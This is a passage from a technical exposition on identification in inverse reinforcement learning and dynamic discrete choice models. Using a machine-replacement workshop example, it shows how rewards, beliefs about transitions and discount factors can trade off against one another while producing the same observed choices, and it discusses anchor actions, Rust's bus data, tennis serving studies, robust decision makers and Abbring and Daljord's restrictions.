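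We can also let the observer choose the value function and work back to the reward. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) this appears as a lemma for problems with a last period. For any value function she likes, exactly one reward produces both that value function and the observed choices. In a problem without a last period, that reward is

$$r(s,a)=\sigma\log\pi(a|s)+V(s)-\beta E[V(s')|s,a].$$

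The same log therefore fits both an operator who would pay a large sum for a good machine and one who would pay to get rid of it. Improving the fitting algorithm can't resolve this. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes this point for maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit these models. Adding a potential doesn't change the likelihood, so the algorithm needs another rule to choose one reward.

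The argument carries over to continuous states, such as an engine's mileage, if we replace the sums with integrals and keep the potentials bounded. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) gives both directions in this form, for finitely many actions and no last period. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) allows continuous actions as well as continuous states. It assumes a last period, so its potentials may change from one period to the next and must be zero once the problem ends.

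Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that two rewards give the same probabilities for all possible records exactly when the rewards differ by a potential plus an arbitrary change to state–action pairs that occur with probability zero. For example, suppose a machine could in principle be flooded, but neither keeping nor replacing a machine ever leads to a flooded one. The log contains no choices for that state, so the observer can assign it any rewards. This freedom doesn't affect what she infers about good and worn machines, because the operator never expects a flood.

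### The log of the choice probabilities as a reward

One member of the class needs no calculation at all. Set

$$r(s,a)=\sigma\log\pi(a|s).$$

For the workshop, the reward $\sigma\log\pi(a|s)$ is −0.223 for keeping a good machine, −1.609 for replacing it, and −0.693 for either action with a worn one. If the value function is zero everywhere, $Q$ equals the reward, and the value of each state is $\sigma\log\sum_a\pi(a|s)=\sigma\log1=0$, which is consistent. The logit formula then gives the observed probabilities. In terms of potentials, this is the original reward transformed with $h=-V$, where $V$ is the original reward's value function.

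The discount factor and the transition law enter the Bellman equation only as multipliers of future values, which are all zero here. So this reward reproduces the operator's choices under every discount factor and every transition law. The operator would replace 20% of good machines and 50% of worn ones whether they ignored tomorrow or cared about it almost as much as today, and whether they believed that machines never wear out or that replacements always arrive worn. If the observer doesn't know $\beta$ or the operator's beliefs, this one reward proves that choices can't identify the three primitives jointly.

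This reward is strange but coherent as a motive. The operator gets a reward of −1.609 for replacing a good machine, but does so only when a shock favours it, and on those occasions the shock averages 1.609. The reward and the average shock cancel in the same way for every action, so no machine is better to have than any other. The rule-follower was indifferent between machines for a similar reason.

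Rawat and Rust call the log of the choice probabilities a "trivial estimator" of the reward, because it fits the choices perfectly whatever the agent's true reward is. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that if the candidate rewards are the logs of a set of policies, their version of IRL has the same solution as imitation, in which those policies are fitted directly to the data by maximum likelihood. The log-policy reward is still useful for comparing policies in an unchanged environment, where van der Laan and colleagues use it in place of the true reward.

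### Magnac and Thesmar's proposition

Magnac and Thesmar describe the ambiguity without potentials. They work mainly with two periods of data and take one action as the reference. The observer fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, the reward of the reference action in every current state, and its value in every state next period. Their Proposition 2 shows that only one set of rewards for the remaining actions is then compatible with the data. But if she fixes these things differently, she can again find compatible rewards, so she cannot use the data to decide how to fix them.

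With Gumbel shocks and the reference action labelled 0, the unique rewards are

$$r(s,a)=r(s,0)+\sigma\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(0|s)}-\beta\Big(E[V(s')|s,a]-E[V(s')|s,0]\Big),$$

where $V(s')=Q(s',0)-\sigma\log\pi(0|s')$. The observer has either measured or fixed everything on the right.

Magnac and Thesmar have to list next period's values separately because their data end in that period. In a stationary infinite-horizon problem, the rewards of the reference action determine its future values. The observer then has $|S|$ numbers left to choose, which is also the dimension of the class of potentials. Magnac and Thesmar add that the ambiguity would be larger if the discount factor or the shock distribution could vary with the state.

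They also show what the data identify if only the discount factor and the shock distribution are known. The observer can compare taking action $a$ now and the reference action next period with taking the reference action in both periods. Under either plan, the agent chooses optimally afterwards. Suppose replacing is the reference action and the machine is worn. The operator can run it for one more period and then replace it, or replace it now and replace the new machine next period. Either way, the third period begins with a good machine.

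Under the original reward, running the worn machine and then replacing it earns $0.825+0.9\times0=0.825$, and replacing twice earns 0. Under the altered reward, the totals are $0.925+0.9\times1=1.825$ and $1+0.9\times0=1$, so the difference is still 0.825. The observer can therefore determine exactly how much better one of these two-period plans is than the other, even though she can't tell which action earns more in the worn state today.

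### The anchor action

Economists usually get rid of the ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every state. This is the anchor action, $a_s$, and its reward is most often set to zero. It doesn't have to be the same action everywhere. Combining the logit formula with the Bellman equation for the anchor gives

$$V(s)=r(s,a_s)-\sigma\log\pi(a_s|s)+\beta E[V(s')|s,a_s].$$

Only $V$ is unknown here, and the usual substitution argument shows that the solution is unique. Adding $\sigma\log\pi(a|s)$ to $V(s)$ then gives each $Q(s,a)$, and subtracting the discounted expected value of the next state from $Q(s,a)$ gives each reward.

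If she assumes that replacing earns 0 in both states, this equation gives the values we already know, 16.09 for a good machine and 15.18 for a worn one. She then recovers the true rewards for keeping a machine, 1.799 for a good one and 0.825 for a worn one, because her assumption happens to be true.

She could equally have treated keeping the machine as doing nothing and set its reward to zero. The same steps then give −1.002 for replacing a good machine and 0.769 for replacing a worn one. This operator looks much like the scrap dealer, who profits from trading in worn machines and would rather have a worn one. The table shows this reward with the other three, and all four imply replacement probabilities of 0.2 for a good machine and 0.5 for a worn one.

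| Reward | Keep good | Replace good | Keep worn | Replace worn | $V(\text{good})$ | $V(\text{worn})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, or replacing anchored at 0 | 1.799 | 0 | 0.825 | 0 | 16.09 | 15.18 |
| Potential of 0 for good, 1 for worn | 1.349 | 0 | 0.925 | 1 | 16.09 | 16.18 |
| Log of the choice probabilities | −0.223 | −1.609 | −0.693 | −0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeping anchored at 0 | 0 | −1.002 | 0 | 0.769 | 6.08 | 6.93 |

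Researchers disagree somewhat about how much an anchor assumes. Kang calls it "a *normalization*, not a restriction", because it doesn't limit the preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Abbring and Daljord take a position in between in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018). They say that data can't refute the anchor without further restrictions, but that the anchor may still affect the model's predictions.

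Kang is right that the anchor doesn't restrict behaviour, since the observer can fit any choice probabilities with any anchor. But "normalisation" suggests fixing a single number, like the zero point of a thermometer, and an anchor fixes $|S|$ of them. The habit makes sense for agents who don't look ahead ($\beta=0$). They only compare actions within a state, so we can set one reward to zero in each state without affecting any choice. An agent who looks ahead also cares which state comes next, so rewards in different states have to be comparable.

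In the workshop, anchoring the reward for replacing at zero is harmless if replacement costs the same whatever the old machine's condition, because it then shifts all four rewards by the same amount. But suppose the supplier gives a trade-in allowance of 1 for a good machine and nothing for a worn one. The true rewards for keeping a good machine and a worn one would then be 3.249 and 1.725. An observer who anchored replacing at zero would still report 1.799 and 0.825, and could not detect the mistake from the log. In his bus study, Rust assumed that replacing an engine cost the same at every mileage. This could be false if, for example, an engine's scrap price depended on its mileage.

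The anchor is justified when the observer has evidence for it other than the choices. The best case is Rust's firm with a known scrap value, where the observer knows the whole $Q$ of leaving, not just one period's reward. The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reports that Myrto Kalouptsidi's 2014 study of bulk shipping used additional data instead of a normalisation.

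Van der Laan and colleagues suggest that an outside option may reasonably have a reward of zero. They also prove that the observer can know just the average reward in each state under some fixed policy, without knowing the reward of any single action. She might learn this average from a separate dataset that records rewards. Some researchers instead require the rewards in each state to sum to zero. That also picks out a single reward, but there's no obvious reason why the workshop's true rewards should satisfy it.

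### When the shock distribution is unknown

We have assumed so far that the observer knows how the shocks are distributed, but in practice she rarely has evidence for that either. Suppose the shocks are normal instead of Gumbel, with the same variance. For an operator who keeps 80% of good machines, the difference in $Q$ must then be 1.527 instead of 1.386. If the reward for replacing is fixed at zero, the rewards for keeping are 1.979 and 0.905, about a tenth higher than before, and both distributions fit the choice probabilities perfectly.

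If she knows only that the shocks average zero and have the same distribution in every state, she learns much less. The operator keeps good machines more often than worn ones, so the difference in $Q$ between keeping and replacing must be larger for a good machine. She can't tell the size or even the sign of either difference, because a lopsided distribution can average zero while favouring one action most of the time. If she also assumes that the two shocks are independent and identically distributed, their gap is symmetric around zero, so the even split for worn machines means that the two $Q$s are equal.

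For agents with two actions, Norets and Tang (2014) prove in *Semiparametric Inference in Dynamic Binary Choice Models* that the rewards are only partially identified when the shock distribution is unknown. This holds even if the observer assumes a general shape for the rewards or a formula with a few parameters, so an anchor is not enough to identify them fully.

*Semiparametric Identification of Dynamic Multinomial Choice Models* (Norets, 2011) shows that the observer need not search through every possible distribution of the shocks, because only a finite list of numbers matters. For each state and action, the choice probabilities depend on the distribution only through the differences in $Q$ and the average shocks when the agent picks that action. The shocks that lead to that choice form a convex region, so their average must lie inside it. Conversely, any point inside the region is the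 average of some suitable distribution. The observer can therefore test whether a candidate reward fits by checking a finite set of equations and inequalities. These are linear and easy for a computer to solve when there are two actions, but with more actions they involve products of unknowns, and Norets proposes exploring the possible answers by random sampling.

Norets keeps Rust's assumption that, given the state, past shocks carry no information about new ones, and calls it perhaps the strongest in the model. The later *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2022) also leaves the shock distribution unspecified. Its method allows for a set of answers, so it needs no special adjustment when the reward is very flexible or the discount factor is unknown.

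Norets and Tang applied their approach to Rust's bus engine data. The assumed shock distribution considerably affected the estimated rewards, but its effect on the predicted replacement probabilities after a change in the environment could be small in most states.

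## What choices say about the agent's beliefs about transitions

So far, we have assumed that the observer knows what the operator expects each action to lead to. In practice, the observer can measure only the true transition law, and only for the actions the operator keeps taking. We write $p_0(s'|s,a)$ for the true law and continue to write $p(s'|s,a)$ for the law the operator believes in.

### Every belief fits with some reward

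Suppose the operator may be wrong about how often a good machine wears out if kept, and call the believed probability $q$. The observer knows that $\beta=0.9$, that replacing earns 0, and that the operator expects every replacement to be good. Together with the choice probabilities, these facts fix the two values at 16.09 and 15.18, whatever $q$ is. The choices also tell her that the $Q$ of keeping a good machine exceeds the $Q$ of replacing it by 1.386, so

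$$1.386=r(\text{good},\text{keep})-0.9\,q\,\big[V(\text{good})-V(\text{worn})\big],\qquad r(\text{good},\text{keep})=1.386+0.825\,q.$$

Three operators with different beliefs about wear all replace 20% of good machines and 50% of worn ones. Keeping a good machine earns 1.799 for the operator who correctly believes that $q=1/2$, 2.211 for the one who wrongly thinks a good machine always wears out, and 1.386 for the one who wrongly thinks it never does. The more wear an operator expects, the more a good machine must earn today to make keeping it equally attractive.

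The same trade works for any belief about any action. Take another transition law $\tilde p$ and set

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\Big(E_p[V(s')|s,a]-E_{\tilde p}[V(s')|s,a]\Big).$$

An agent with reward $\tilde r$ and belief $\tilde p$ has the same $Q$ as before, and therefore the same values and choices. So choices alone can't rule out any belief. In the workshop this adds four dimensions of freedom, one for each believed probability, to the two that come from potentials. (The log-policy reward, as we saw, doesn't even need adjusting.)

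The operators would start making different choices from each other if they learned the true wear rate. The one who earns 2.211 would learn that good machines last longer than expected, and would then replace 16% of good machines and 58% of worn ones. The one who earns 1.799 would keep making the same choices as before.

### Rational expectations and the actions nobody takes

Rational expectations removes this freedom by setting $p$ equal to $p_0$, which the observer can estimate by counting transitions. Some recent IRL methods are called "model-free" because they estimate the reward directly from observed transitions, without writing down a transition law. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods still assume rational expectations, since they treat the transitions observed after each action as if they were drawn from the agent's beliefs.

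The usual defence of the assumption is that people learn from experience. But experience covers only the actions that somebody took, as the econometrician Charles Manski pointed out in a 1993 paper on learning from others' experience. A school-leaver can see what graduates earn, but not what they would have earned without a degree. An econometrician trying to work out what the school-leaver ought to expect has the same gap in her data.

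If there are no shocks and a hundred neighbouring workshops replace every worn machine, a new operator who reads their logs learns nothing about what happens to a worn machine that stays in use. The logs therefore can't correct a wrong belief about this, and the observer can't use them to find the true probability and substitute it for the operator's belief.

Shocks solve this in principle. Gumbel shocks give every action a positive probability in every state, so an endless log eventually shows what each action leads to in every state that keeps recurring. Trial-and-error learning has a similar requirement. Q-learning, which estimates $Q$ from experience, is guaranteed to converge only if the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often, which it won't do if it always takes the action that looks best. The entropy bonus in maximum-entropy methods keeps the learner trying other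 actions.

The solution assumes that shocks affect the next state only through the chosen action. This assumption fails if healthy-sounding machines last longer and the operator keeps only the good machines that sound healthy. The wear rate among kept machines then understates the rate for good machines in general. "Eventually" may also be a long time. If the shocks were a tenth as large, the operator would replace a good machine about once in 250,000 visits.

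### When more of the same data cannot help

Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, work out when a record can separate two given models of the environment. In their models, the next observation may depend on the whole history, through a finite memory. They call two models equivalent relative to a policy if both assign the same likelihood to every history that the policy can generate. The consequence for learning is immediate. By Bayes' rule,

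$$\frac{\Pr(M|h)}{\Pr(M'|h)}=\frac{\Pr(M)}{\Pr(M')}\times\frac{L_M(h)}{L_{M'}(h)},$$

where $L_M(h)$ is the probability that model $M$ gives to the observations in history $h$, given the actions. If the two likelihoods are always equal, the odds stay where they started, however long the record grows.

One example is a freight planner who avoids a route for one period after each late delivery on it. In one model lateness persists into the next period, and in the other it doesn't. Both models make the same predictions for every shipment the planner sends, so the planner's records can never test the belief that lateness persists. A single shipment on the same route in the period after a late delivery would test it.

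A policy can visit every state without revealing which model of the transitions is true, as Murjani and Patel show with a maze. The first signal is left or right with equal probability. In one model, running to the end of the corridor brings up the same signal again; in the other, it brings up a fresh coin toss. An agent that always waits sees only coin tosses under both models. It passes through both memory states of the first model, each with probability 1/2, but can't tell which model is true because it never runs.

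To decide such cases, they run the two models side by side on the same history. The models are equivalent relative to the policy exactly when the policy has no chance of reaching a pair of internal states and taking an action there on which the models disagree. When the models are not equivalent, the algorithm finds the state and action that distinguish them. It agreed with a brute-force search on all 3,700 pairs of models they tried. It only compares two models already written down, so it can't identify a model the observer hasn't thought of.

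These results concern the true transition law, but they also weaken the case for rational expectations. The planner's rule follows from its belief, and following that rule prevents it from finding out whether the belief is true, so even a patient and careful planner may remain wrong indefinitely.

### Inferring beliefs from a known reward

The observer can also run the inference the other way. If she knows that keeping a good machine earns 1.799, the first equation of this section gives

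$$q=\frac{1.799-1.386}{0.825}=\frac12.$$

The operator therefore believes that a good machine that is kept wears out half the time. The observer can compare this belief with the true rate in the log, so she doesn't have to assume it is correct.

This calculation took the other beliefs as given. Suppose instead that the observer knows all four rewards and the discount factor but none of the beliefs. Let $d$ be the believed chance that a new machine arrives worn, whichever machine it replaces, and $m$ the believed chance that a kept worn machine stays worn. The choices then give $q-d=1/2$ and $m-d=1$. Since $m$ can't exceed 1 and $d$ can't be negative, the second equation holds only if $m=1$ and $d=0$, so $q$ is again 1/2.

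The observer is lucky here, because the operator's beliefs about worn machines and replacements are as extreme as probabilities can be. Suppose keeping a worn machine earned 0.5 instead of 0.825, and the choice probabilities and other rewards were the same. Then $m-d$ would be 0.61, and many beliefs would fit:

| Believed chance of a worn machine next period | Trusts the supplier | Distrusts the supplier |
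|---|---|---|
| after keeping a good machine | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| after replacing either machine | 0 | 0.30 |
| after keeping a worn machine | 0.61 | 0.91 |

The operator who distrusts the supplier expects 30 percentage points more risk after every action, which makes the future look worse but doesn't favour one action over another. In general, there are more unknown beliefs than choice probabilities, so even an observer who knows the reward exactly usually has to restrict the beliefs to recover them.

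### What professional tennis players believe about their serves

Sport is one of the few settings in which an observer can plausibly claim to know the reward. Anderson, Rosen, Rust and colleagues (2024) used this in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* to study the beliefs of professional servers.

In tennis, one player serves for a whole service game, which ends when someone has won at least four points and leads by at least two. A server who misses the first serve of a point gets a second. The data come from the Match Charting Project, in which volunteers record professional matches shot by shot, including whether each serve went to the receiver's left, right or body. The main analysis covers elite men on hard courts. It has about ten times as many serves for each pair of players as the best-known earlier study, by Mark Walker and John Wooders. That study found that serves to the left and right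 won equally often.

The model has 324 states. Each combines the score with the directions of the two previous first serves, which are included because a player may serve or return better after repeating a stroke. The server's reward is 1 for winning the service game and 0 for losing it. The relevant beliefs are about the chance that a serve in each direction lands in, and the chance of winning the rally if it does. Estimating the serving strategy and these chances separately in every state would take 4,536 parameters per pair of players. The formula used instead has 44 parameters, of which 32 describe the chances.

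They first asked whether the servers were playing well. In equilibrium, a server who mixes directions must have the same chance of winning the game with each of them, since otherwise he could win more often by using the better one more. They reject this for most of the elite players, including Federer, Nadal and Djokovic. With the best serving strategy, Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Djokovic would rise from 71% to 91.5%, and Djokovic's against Nadal from 83% to 93.7%. The gains are this large partly because the scoring magnifies small advantages. A server who wins 55% of points instead of 50% wins 62.3% of games. The gains also depend on the receiver not adapting. Under the best strategy, the server always chooses the same direction in a given state, so a receiver would eventually learn it, and the authors don't recommend it to players.

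To find out why the servers fall short, Anderson and colleagues fitted three models of how far ahead a server looks. In the first, the server thinks only about the current serve and so would treat first and second serves alike, which their tests usually reject. In the second, the server looks ahead to the end of the game, but would have to hold beliefs more pessimistic than the measured chances, and their tests nearly always reject this model too. In the third, which usually fits best, the server tries to win the current point and ignores the rest of the game.

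Given the beliefs this model implies, the servers do almost as well as they could, and planning the whole game would gain them very little. The authors conclude that the servers optimise competently but misjudge their own and their opponents' strengths. Rawat and Rust cite laboratory experiments with similar results, in which people's mistakes came from beliefs that departed from Bayes' rule.

This is probably the best evidence we have that rational expectations can fail among experienced people with strong incentives. But the inferred beliefs depend on what the analyst assumes about the server's reward and how far ahead the server looks. If a server also wants to save energy, or to keep a favourite serve in reserve for a tie-break, the same serves imply different beliefs. Still, winning is a much safer guess about a tennis player's reward than any an observer could make about the reward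 in the workshop.

### Learning beliefs from many rewards

A tennis player has one reward, but the designer of a machine can give it many in turn and watch what it does under each. Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, asks how much of a transition law these observations would reveal in the ideal case, where the observer knows the discount factor and sees the optimal actions for every reward of a given kind. There are no shocks, so the observer sees only which actions are best.

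Start with rewards of the form $r(s,a)$, the kind we have used so far. Two transition laws $p$ and $\tilde p$ are equivalent if they give the same optimal actions in every state for every such reward. We can find all the equivalent laws with the help of potentials. If the reward is zero everywhere, every action is optimal, and adding a potential $v$ doesn't change that. So under $p$, every action is optimal for the reward $v(s)-\beta E_p[v(s')|s,a]$. If $\tilde p$ is equivalent, every action must be optimal for this reward under $\tilde p$ too, which means that it must also come from some potential $w$ under $\tilde p$:

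$$v(s)-\beta E_p[v(s')|s,a]=w(s)-\beta E_{\tilde p}[w(s')|s,a]\qquad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

The new potential depends linearly on the old one, so $w=Lv$ for some matrix $L$. Write $P_{s,a}$ for the row of next-state probabilities after taking $a$ in $s$, and $e_s^{\mathsf T}$ for the row vector with a 1 in position $s$ and zeros elsewhere. Solving for the new law gives

$$\tilde P_{s,a}=\Big(P_{s,a}+\tfrac1\beta\, e_s^{\mathsf T}(L-I)\Big)L^{-1},$$

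where $L$ is invertible and each of its rows sums to one. Batra proves that the converse holds as well: whenever this formula yields genuine probabilities, the two laws are equivalent. They then agree about more than which action is best. For every reward and every fixed rule, they also agree on how much the agent gains by departing from the rule once.

If all transition probabilities are positive, the laws equivalent to a given one form a family with $n(n-1)$ dimensions near it, where $n$ is the number of states. With $m$ actions in every state, a transition law has $mn(n-1)$ free parameters, so the ambiguity accounts for a fraction $1/m$ of them. The two operators in the table, for example, have equivalent beliefs. One expects more risk than the other by the same amount after every action, so their best actions are the same for every reward of the form $r(s,a)$. The original workshop's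 transition law has no other equivalent law, because replacements are never worn and kept worn machines never recover, so any equivalent change would make some probability negative.

Choices reveal far more about the agent's beliefs when rewards also depend on the next state, $r(s,a,s')$. For example, suppose the operator is paid 1 if a kept good machine wears out, charged 1 if it doesn't, and paid nothing otherwise. An operator who puts the chance of wear at 1/2 expects to gain nothing from this bet, but one who puts it at 0.8 expects to gain 0.6 and will keep the machine. Batra proves that such bets reveal the believed transition probabilities in every state with at least two actions. The probabilities for a state with only one action can stay hidden only if a reward for visiting that state would never change which actions are optimal anywhere.

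The observer learns least about the agent's transition beliefs when rewards depend only on the current state, $r(s)$. As before, the workshop's operator would either replace both machines or keep both, so the observer can infer only that the operator thinks a machine is more likely to end up worn if kept than if replaced. In general, two transition laws are equivalent in this sense exactly when each rule is optimal for the same set of state rewards under both laws. The observer can check this with a finite list of linear inequalities, but nobody has yet found a formula for all the equivalent laws.

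The result assumes an ideal experiment in which we know the optimal actions for every reward of the chosen kind. Batra leaves open how much a limited set of well-chosen rewards would reveal, and what happens when the observations are noisy. The method also can't be used with most human subjects, because an experimenter who pays people to act can only add to the rewards they already have.

### When the agent can't see the state

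So far the operator has known whether the machine is good or worn, but often an operator has only indirect signs of its condition. With the wear rate of 1/2, an operator who has kept a new machine for two periods and has no evidence of its condition would put the chance that it is still good at 1/4. The operator bases decisions on this probability, so it serves as the state, and it changes with every new sign. The observer must reconstruct it from the signs the operator saw.

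Chang, Garcia and colleagues (2020), in *Structural Estimation of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, study this problem for an agent who updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. As in the ordinary model, the choices and signs don't identify the primitives in general. They do identify the hidden transition law and the remaining rewards if the observer knows the number of hidden states, the agent's initial belief, the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks and the reward of one action in every state. The last three are the usual requirements. As the record grows, later evidence outweighs the initial belief, and the set of possible answers shrinks to the true one.

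They applied the method to a group of buses from Rust's data, treating each engine's condition as a hidden state, good or bad, and mileage as its visible sign. The log-likelihood rose from −4,495 under Rust's model to −3,819. For an engine with 300,000 miles, the estimated maintenance cost is about 28 dollars a month in the good state and 120 in the bad one. Buses whose engines were probably bad also ran fewer miles, which suggests that the company gave them lighter routes. The likelihood covers mileage as well as replacements, so some of the improvement may come from predicting mileage better rather than from explaining Zurcher's decisions better.

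This approach again assumes rational expectations, this time about a state that nobody observes. The agent can be uncertain about that state, but it interprets the signs using the same hidden transition law that generates them, so it can't be mistaken about how engines wear.

### When the agent distrusts its own beliefs

An agent may also have a best guess about the transition law and not trust it. Economists model this caution with a robust decision maker, who imagines that nature will pick a worse law, but at a penalty that grows with its distance from the best guess. Such an agent replaces the expected value of the next state with

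$$-\theta\log E_p\big[e^{-V(s')/\theta}\,\big|\,s,a\big],$$

where $p$ is now the best guess and $\theta$ measures the agent's confidence in it. As $\theta$ grows, the expression approaches the ordinary expected value. When $\theta$ is small, bad outcomes dominate it.

Caution and pessimism can produce the same choices, so an observer who sees an operator act as if half of kept good machines wear out can't tell whether the operator believes it or is playing safe. An operator who is fully confident in the 50% figure behaves as before. If the operator instead has $\theta=1$ and a best guess of 39%, the expression above has the same value, and all the choice probabilities are the same. The same is true with $\theta=0.2$ and a best guess of 9%.

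Christensen (2019), in *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers*, proves a result of this kind for a broad class of models, using asset returns as data instead of choices. Two agents count as equivalent there if their worst-case beliefs satisfy the same pricing equations. For every level of confidence, some best guess leads to exactly the same worst-case law as the agent's. So the observer can't recover the best guess and the confidence together, even if she knows the reward, the discount factor and the worst-case law.

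If the analyst can fix the agent's best guess from other evidence, such as surveys of forecasters, then under further conditions she can use asset returns to recover both the agent's confidence in that guess and the discount factor, at least well enough to distinguish the true values from nearby ones. Christensen took the best guess from a statistical model that mixes several forecasts of economic growth. The estimated worst-case law gave more weight to low growth than the best guess did, and it differed most from the best guess when the economy was already doing badly.

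## What choices say about the discount factor

Beliefs and the discount factor $\beta$ both enter the Bellman equation through the term $\beta E[V(s')|s,a]$. A change in the reward can therefore offset a change in the discount factor, just as it can offset a change in beliefs. To study $\beta$ by itself, we again assume the observer knows the operator's beliefs and the distribution of the shocks.

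### Every discount factor fits with some reward

Take an agent with reward $r$, discount factor $\beta$ and value function $V$. Pick any other discount factor $\tilde\beta$ from 0 up to 1, and set

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)+(\beta-\tilde\beta)\,E[V(s')|s,a].$$

If the new agent's value function is also $V$, its $Q$ is $\tilde r(s,a)+\tilde\beta E[V(s')|s,a]$, which equals the old $Q$. The two agents therefore have the same values and make the same choices, as with a change of beliefs.

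With $\tilde\beta=0$, the new reward is $Q$ itself. An agent who ignores the future but receives $Q(s,a)$ immediately makes the same choices as one who plans ahead. Magnac and Thesmar credit this result to Manski's 1993 paper, which showed that every dynamic model of this kind is observationally equivalent to a static one.

An anchor action doesn't help. If replacing a machine earns 0, then the value of a good machine is $1.609/(1-\beta)$, and a good machine is worth $\log 2.5=0.916$ more than a worn one whatever $\beta$ is. The rewards that fit the log are therefore

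$$r(\text{good},\text{keep})=\log4+\tfrac12\beta\log2.5,\qquad r(\text{worn},\text{keep})=\beta\log2.5.$$

| $\beta$ | Keep good | Keep worn | $V(\text{good})$ | $V(\text{worn})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | 0 | 1.61 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 1.615 | 0.458 | 3.22 | 2.30 |
| 0.9 | 1.799 | 0.825 | 16.09 | 15.18 |

All three operators replace 20% of good machines and 50% of worn ones. The first is indifferent about a worn machine because running it earns no more than replacing it. The third could earn 0.825 by running it for another period, but would then miss out on the better prospects of a new machine. We can't tell from the log whether worn machines are useless or the operator is patient.

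### What a known reward adds

Suppose the observer has seen the workshop's accounts and knows all four rewards. Without shocks, she still learns only a range for $\beta$. The operator keeps good machines and replaces worn ones, so

$$V(\text{good})=\frac{1.799}{(1-\beta)(1+\beta/2)},\qquad V(\text{worn})=\beta V(\text{good}).$$

Replacing a worn machine beats running it for one more period if $V(\text{worn})$ exceeds $0.825+\beta V(\text{worn})$, which simplifies to

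$$\frac{1.799\,\beta}{1+\beta/2}>0.825,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \beta>0.595.$$

An operator with a discount factor $\beta$ below 0.595 would run a worn machine forever. Every higher $\beta$ leads to the same rule, so more data wouldn't narrow the range.

With shocks, the observer needs to know much less. If replacing earns the same in both states, it's enough to know that keeping a machine earns 0.974 more when it is good than when it is worn. Subtracting the two formulas above gives

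$$0.974=\log4-\tfrac12\beta\log2.5,$$

and the only solution is $\beta=0.9$.

However, this estimate of $\beta$ depends on accurate accounts. If the observer wrongly put the difference at 1.2, she would estimate $\beta$ at 0.41. Each error of 0.1 in the difference moves $\beta$ by 0.22, because the operator's prospects vary only modestly between the two states.

### Magnac and Thesmar's restriction on current values

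Observers rarely have such accounts, but they may be able to argue that some change of state alters the agent's prospects without affecting today's reward. If the agent's choices respond to the change, the agent must care about the future. Magnac and Thesmar first formalized this idea in their Proposition 4.

Label the reference action 0, as before, and let $m(s)=V(s)-Q(s,0)$. This is what the agent gains on average from being free to choose in state $s$ instead of having to take the reference action. By the logit formula it equals $-\log\pi(0|s)$, so the observer can compute it from the log. With replacing as the reference action, $m$ is 1.609 for a good machine and 0.693 for a worn one. Writing $V$ as $Q(\cdot,0)+m$ splits the log odds of any other action into two parts:

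$$\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(0|s)}=\beta\Big(E[m(s')|s,a]-E[m(s')|s,0]\Big)+U_a(s),$$

$$U_a(s)=r(s,a)-r(s,0)+\beta\Big(E[Q(s',0)|s,a]-E[Q(s',0)|s,0]\Big).$$

Magnac and Thesmar call $U_a(s)$ the current value of action $a$. As we saw earlier, it compares taking $a$ now and the reference action next period with taking the reference action in both periods.

Now suppose the observer knows two states, $s_1$ and $s_2$, in which the current value of $a$ is the same. Subtracting one state's equation from the other's removes $U_a$. Let $L$ be the difference between the log odds in the two states, and let

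$$D=P_{s_1,a}-P_{s_1,0}-P_{s_2,a}+P_{s_2,0},$$

where $P_{s,a}$ is again the row of next-state probabilities. If we stack the values of $m$ in a column, what remains is

$$L=\beta\,Dm.$$

The observer can compute everything here except $\beta$, so there is one solution as long as $Dm$ isn't zero. This requirement is Magnac and Thesmar's rank condition. It fails if, for example, $m$ is the same in every state, because the change of state then makes no difference to what the agent can expect in the future.

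The observer can check the rank condition in the data, but the assumption of equal current values is much harder to defend. Despite its name, a current value contains $Q(s',0)$, which depends on rewards in the distant future and on $\beta$ itself. Abbring and Daljord, in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, say it's hard to think of natural experiments that would change an agent's prospects without changing the current value. They also point out that applied work often cites Proposition 4 for claims it doesn't prove. For example, one study of housing choice cites it to support the claim that a variable which shifts expectations but not current reward is enough to identify the model.

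### Abbring and Daljord's restriction on rewards

Applied researchers usually have in mind a restriction on the reward itself, $r(s_1,a)=r(s_2,a)$. One of Abbring and Daljord's examples concerns American drug insurance. Patients paid 25% of their costs while their spending for the year was between \$275 and \$2,510, and the full cost from there up to \$5,726. Filling a given prescription plausibly brings the same immediate reward at \$1,000 of spending as at \$2,400, but a patient at \$2,400 is about to lose the subsidy. Patients will cut back before the threshold if they look ahead, but only after it if they don't. In another example, drivers collect points towards a gift when they buy petrol. The points don't change the payoff from today's purchase, but drivers buy more often as they get closer to the gift.

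To see what such a restriction implies, set the reward of the reference action to zero in every state, and let $P_0$ be the transition matrix under that action. Then $V=m+\beta P_0V$, so the observer can compute the whole value function for any $\beta$ she wants to try: $V=(I-\beta P_0)^{-1}m$. Comparing the log odds in $s_1$ and $s_2$ now gives

$$L=\beta\,D\,(I-\beta P_0)^{-1}m=\beta\,Dm+\beta^2DP_0m+\beta^3DP_0^2m+\cdots.$$

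The first term on the right is Magnac and Thesmar's. The other terms appear because the future value of the reference action may differ between the two states.

Abbring and Daljord prove that this equation has only finitely many solutions below any fixed bound less than 1. They assume that $L$ or $Dm$ is nonzero, so the two sides aren't equal for every $\beta$. The right-hand side is a convergent power series, and a nonconstant power series takes any given value only at isolated points.

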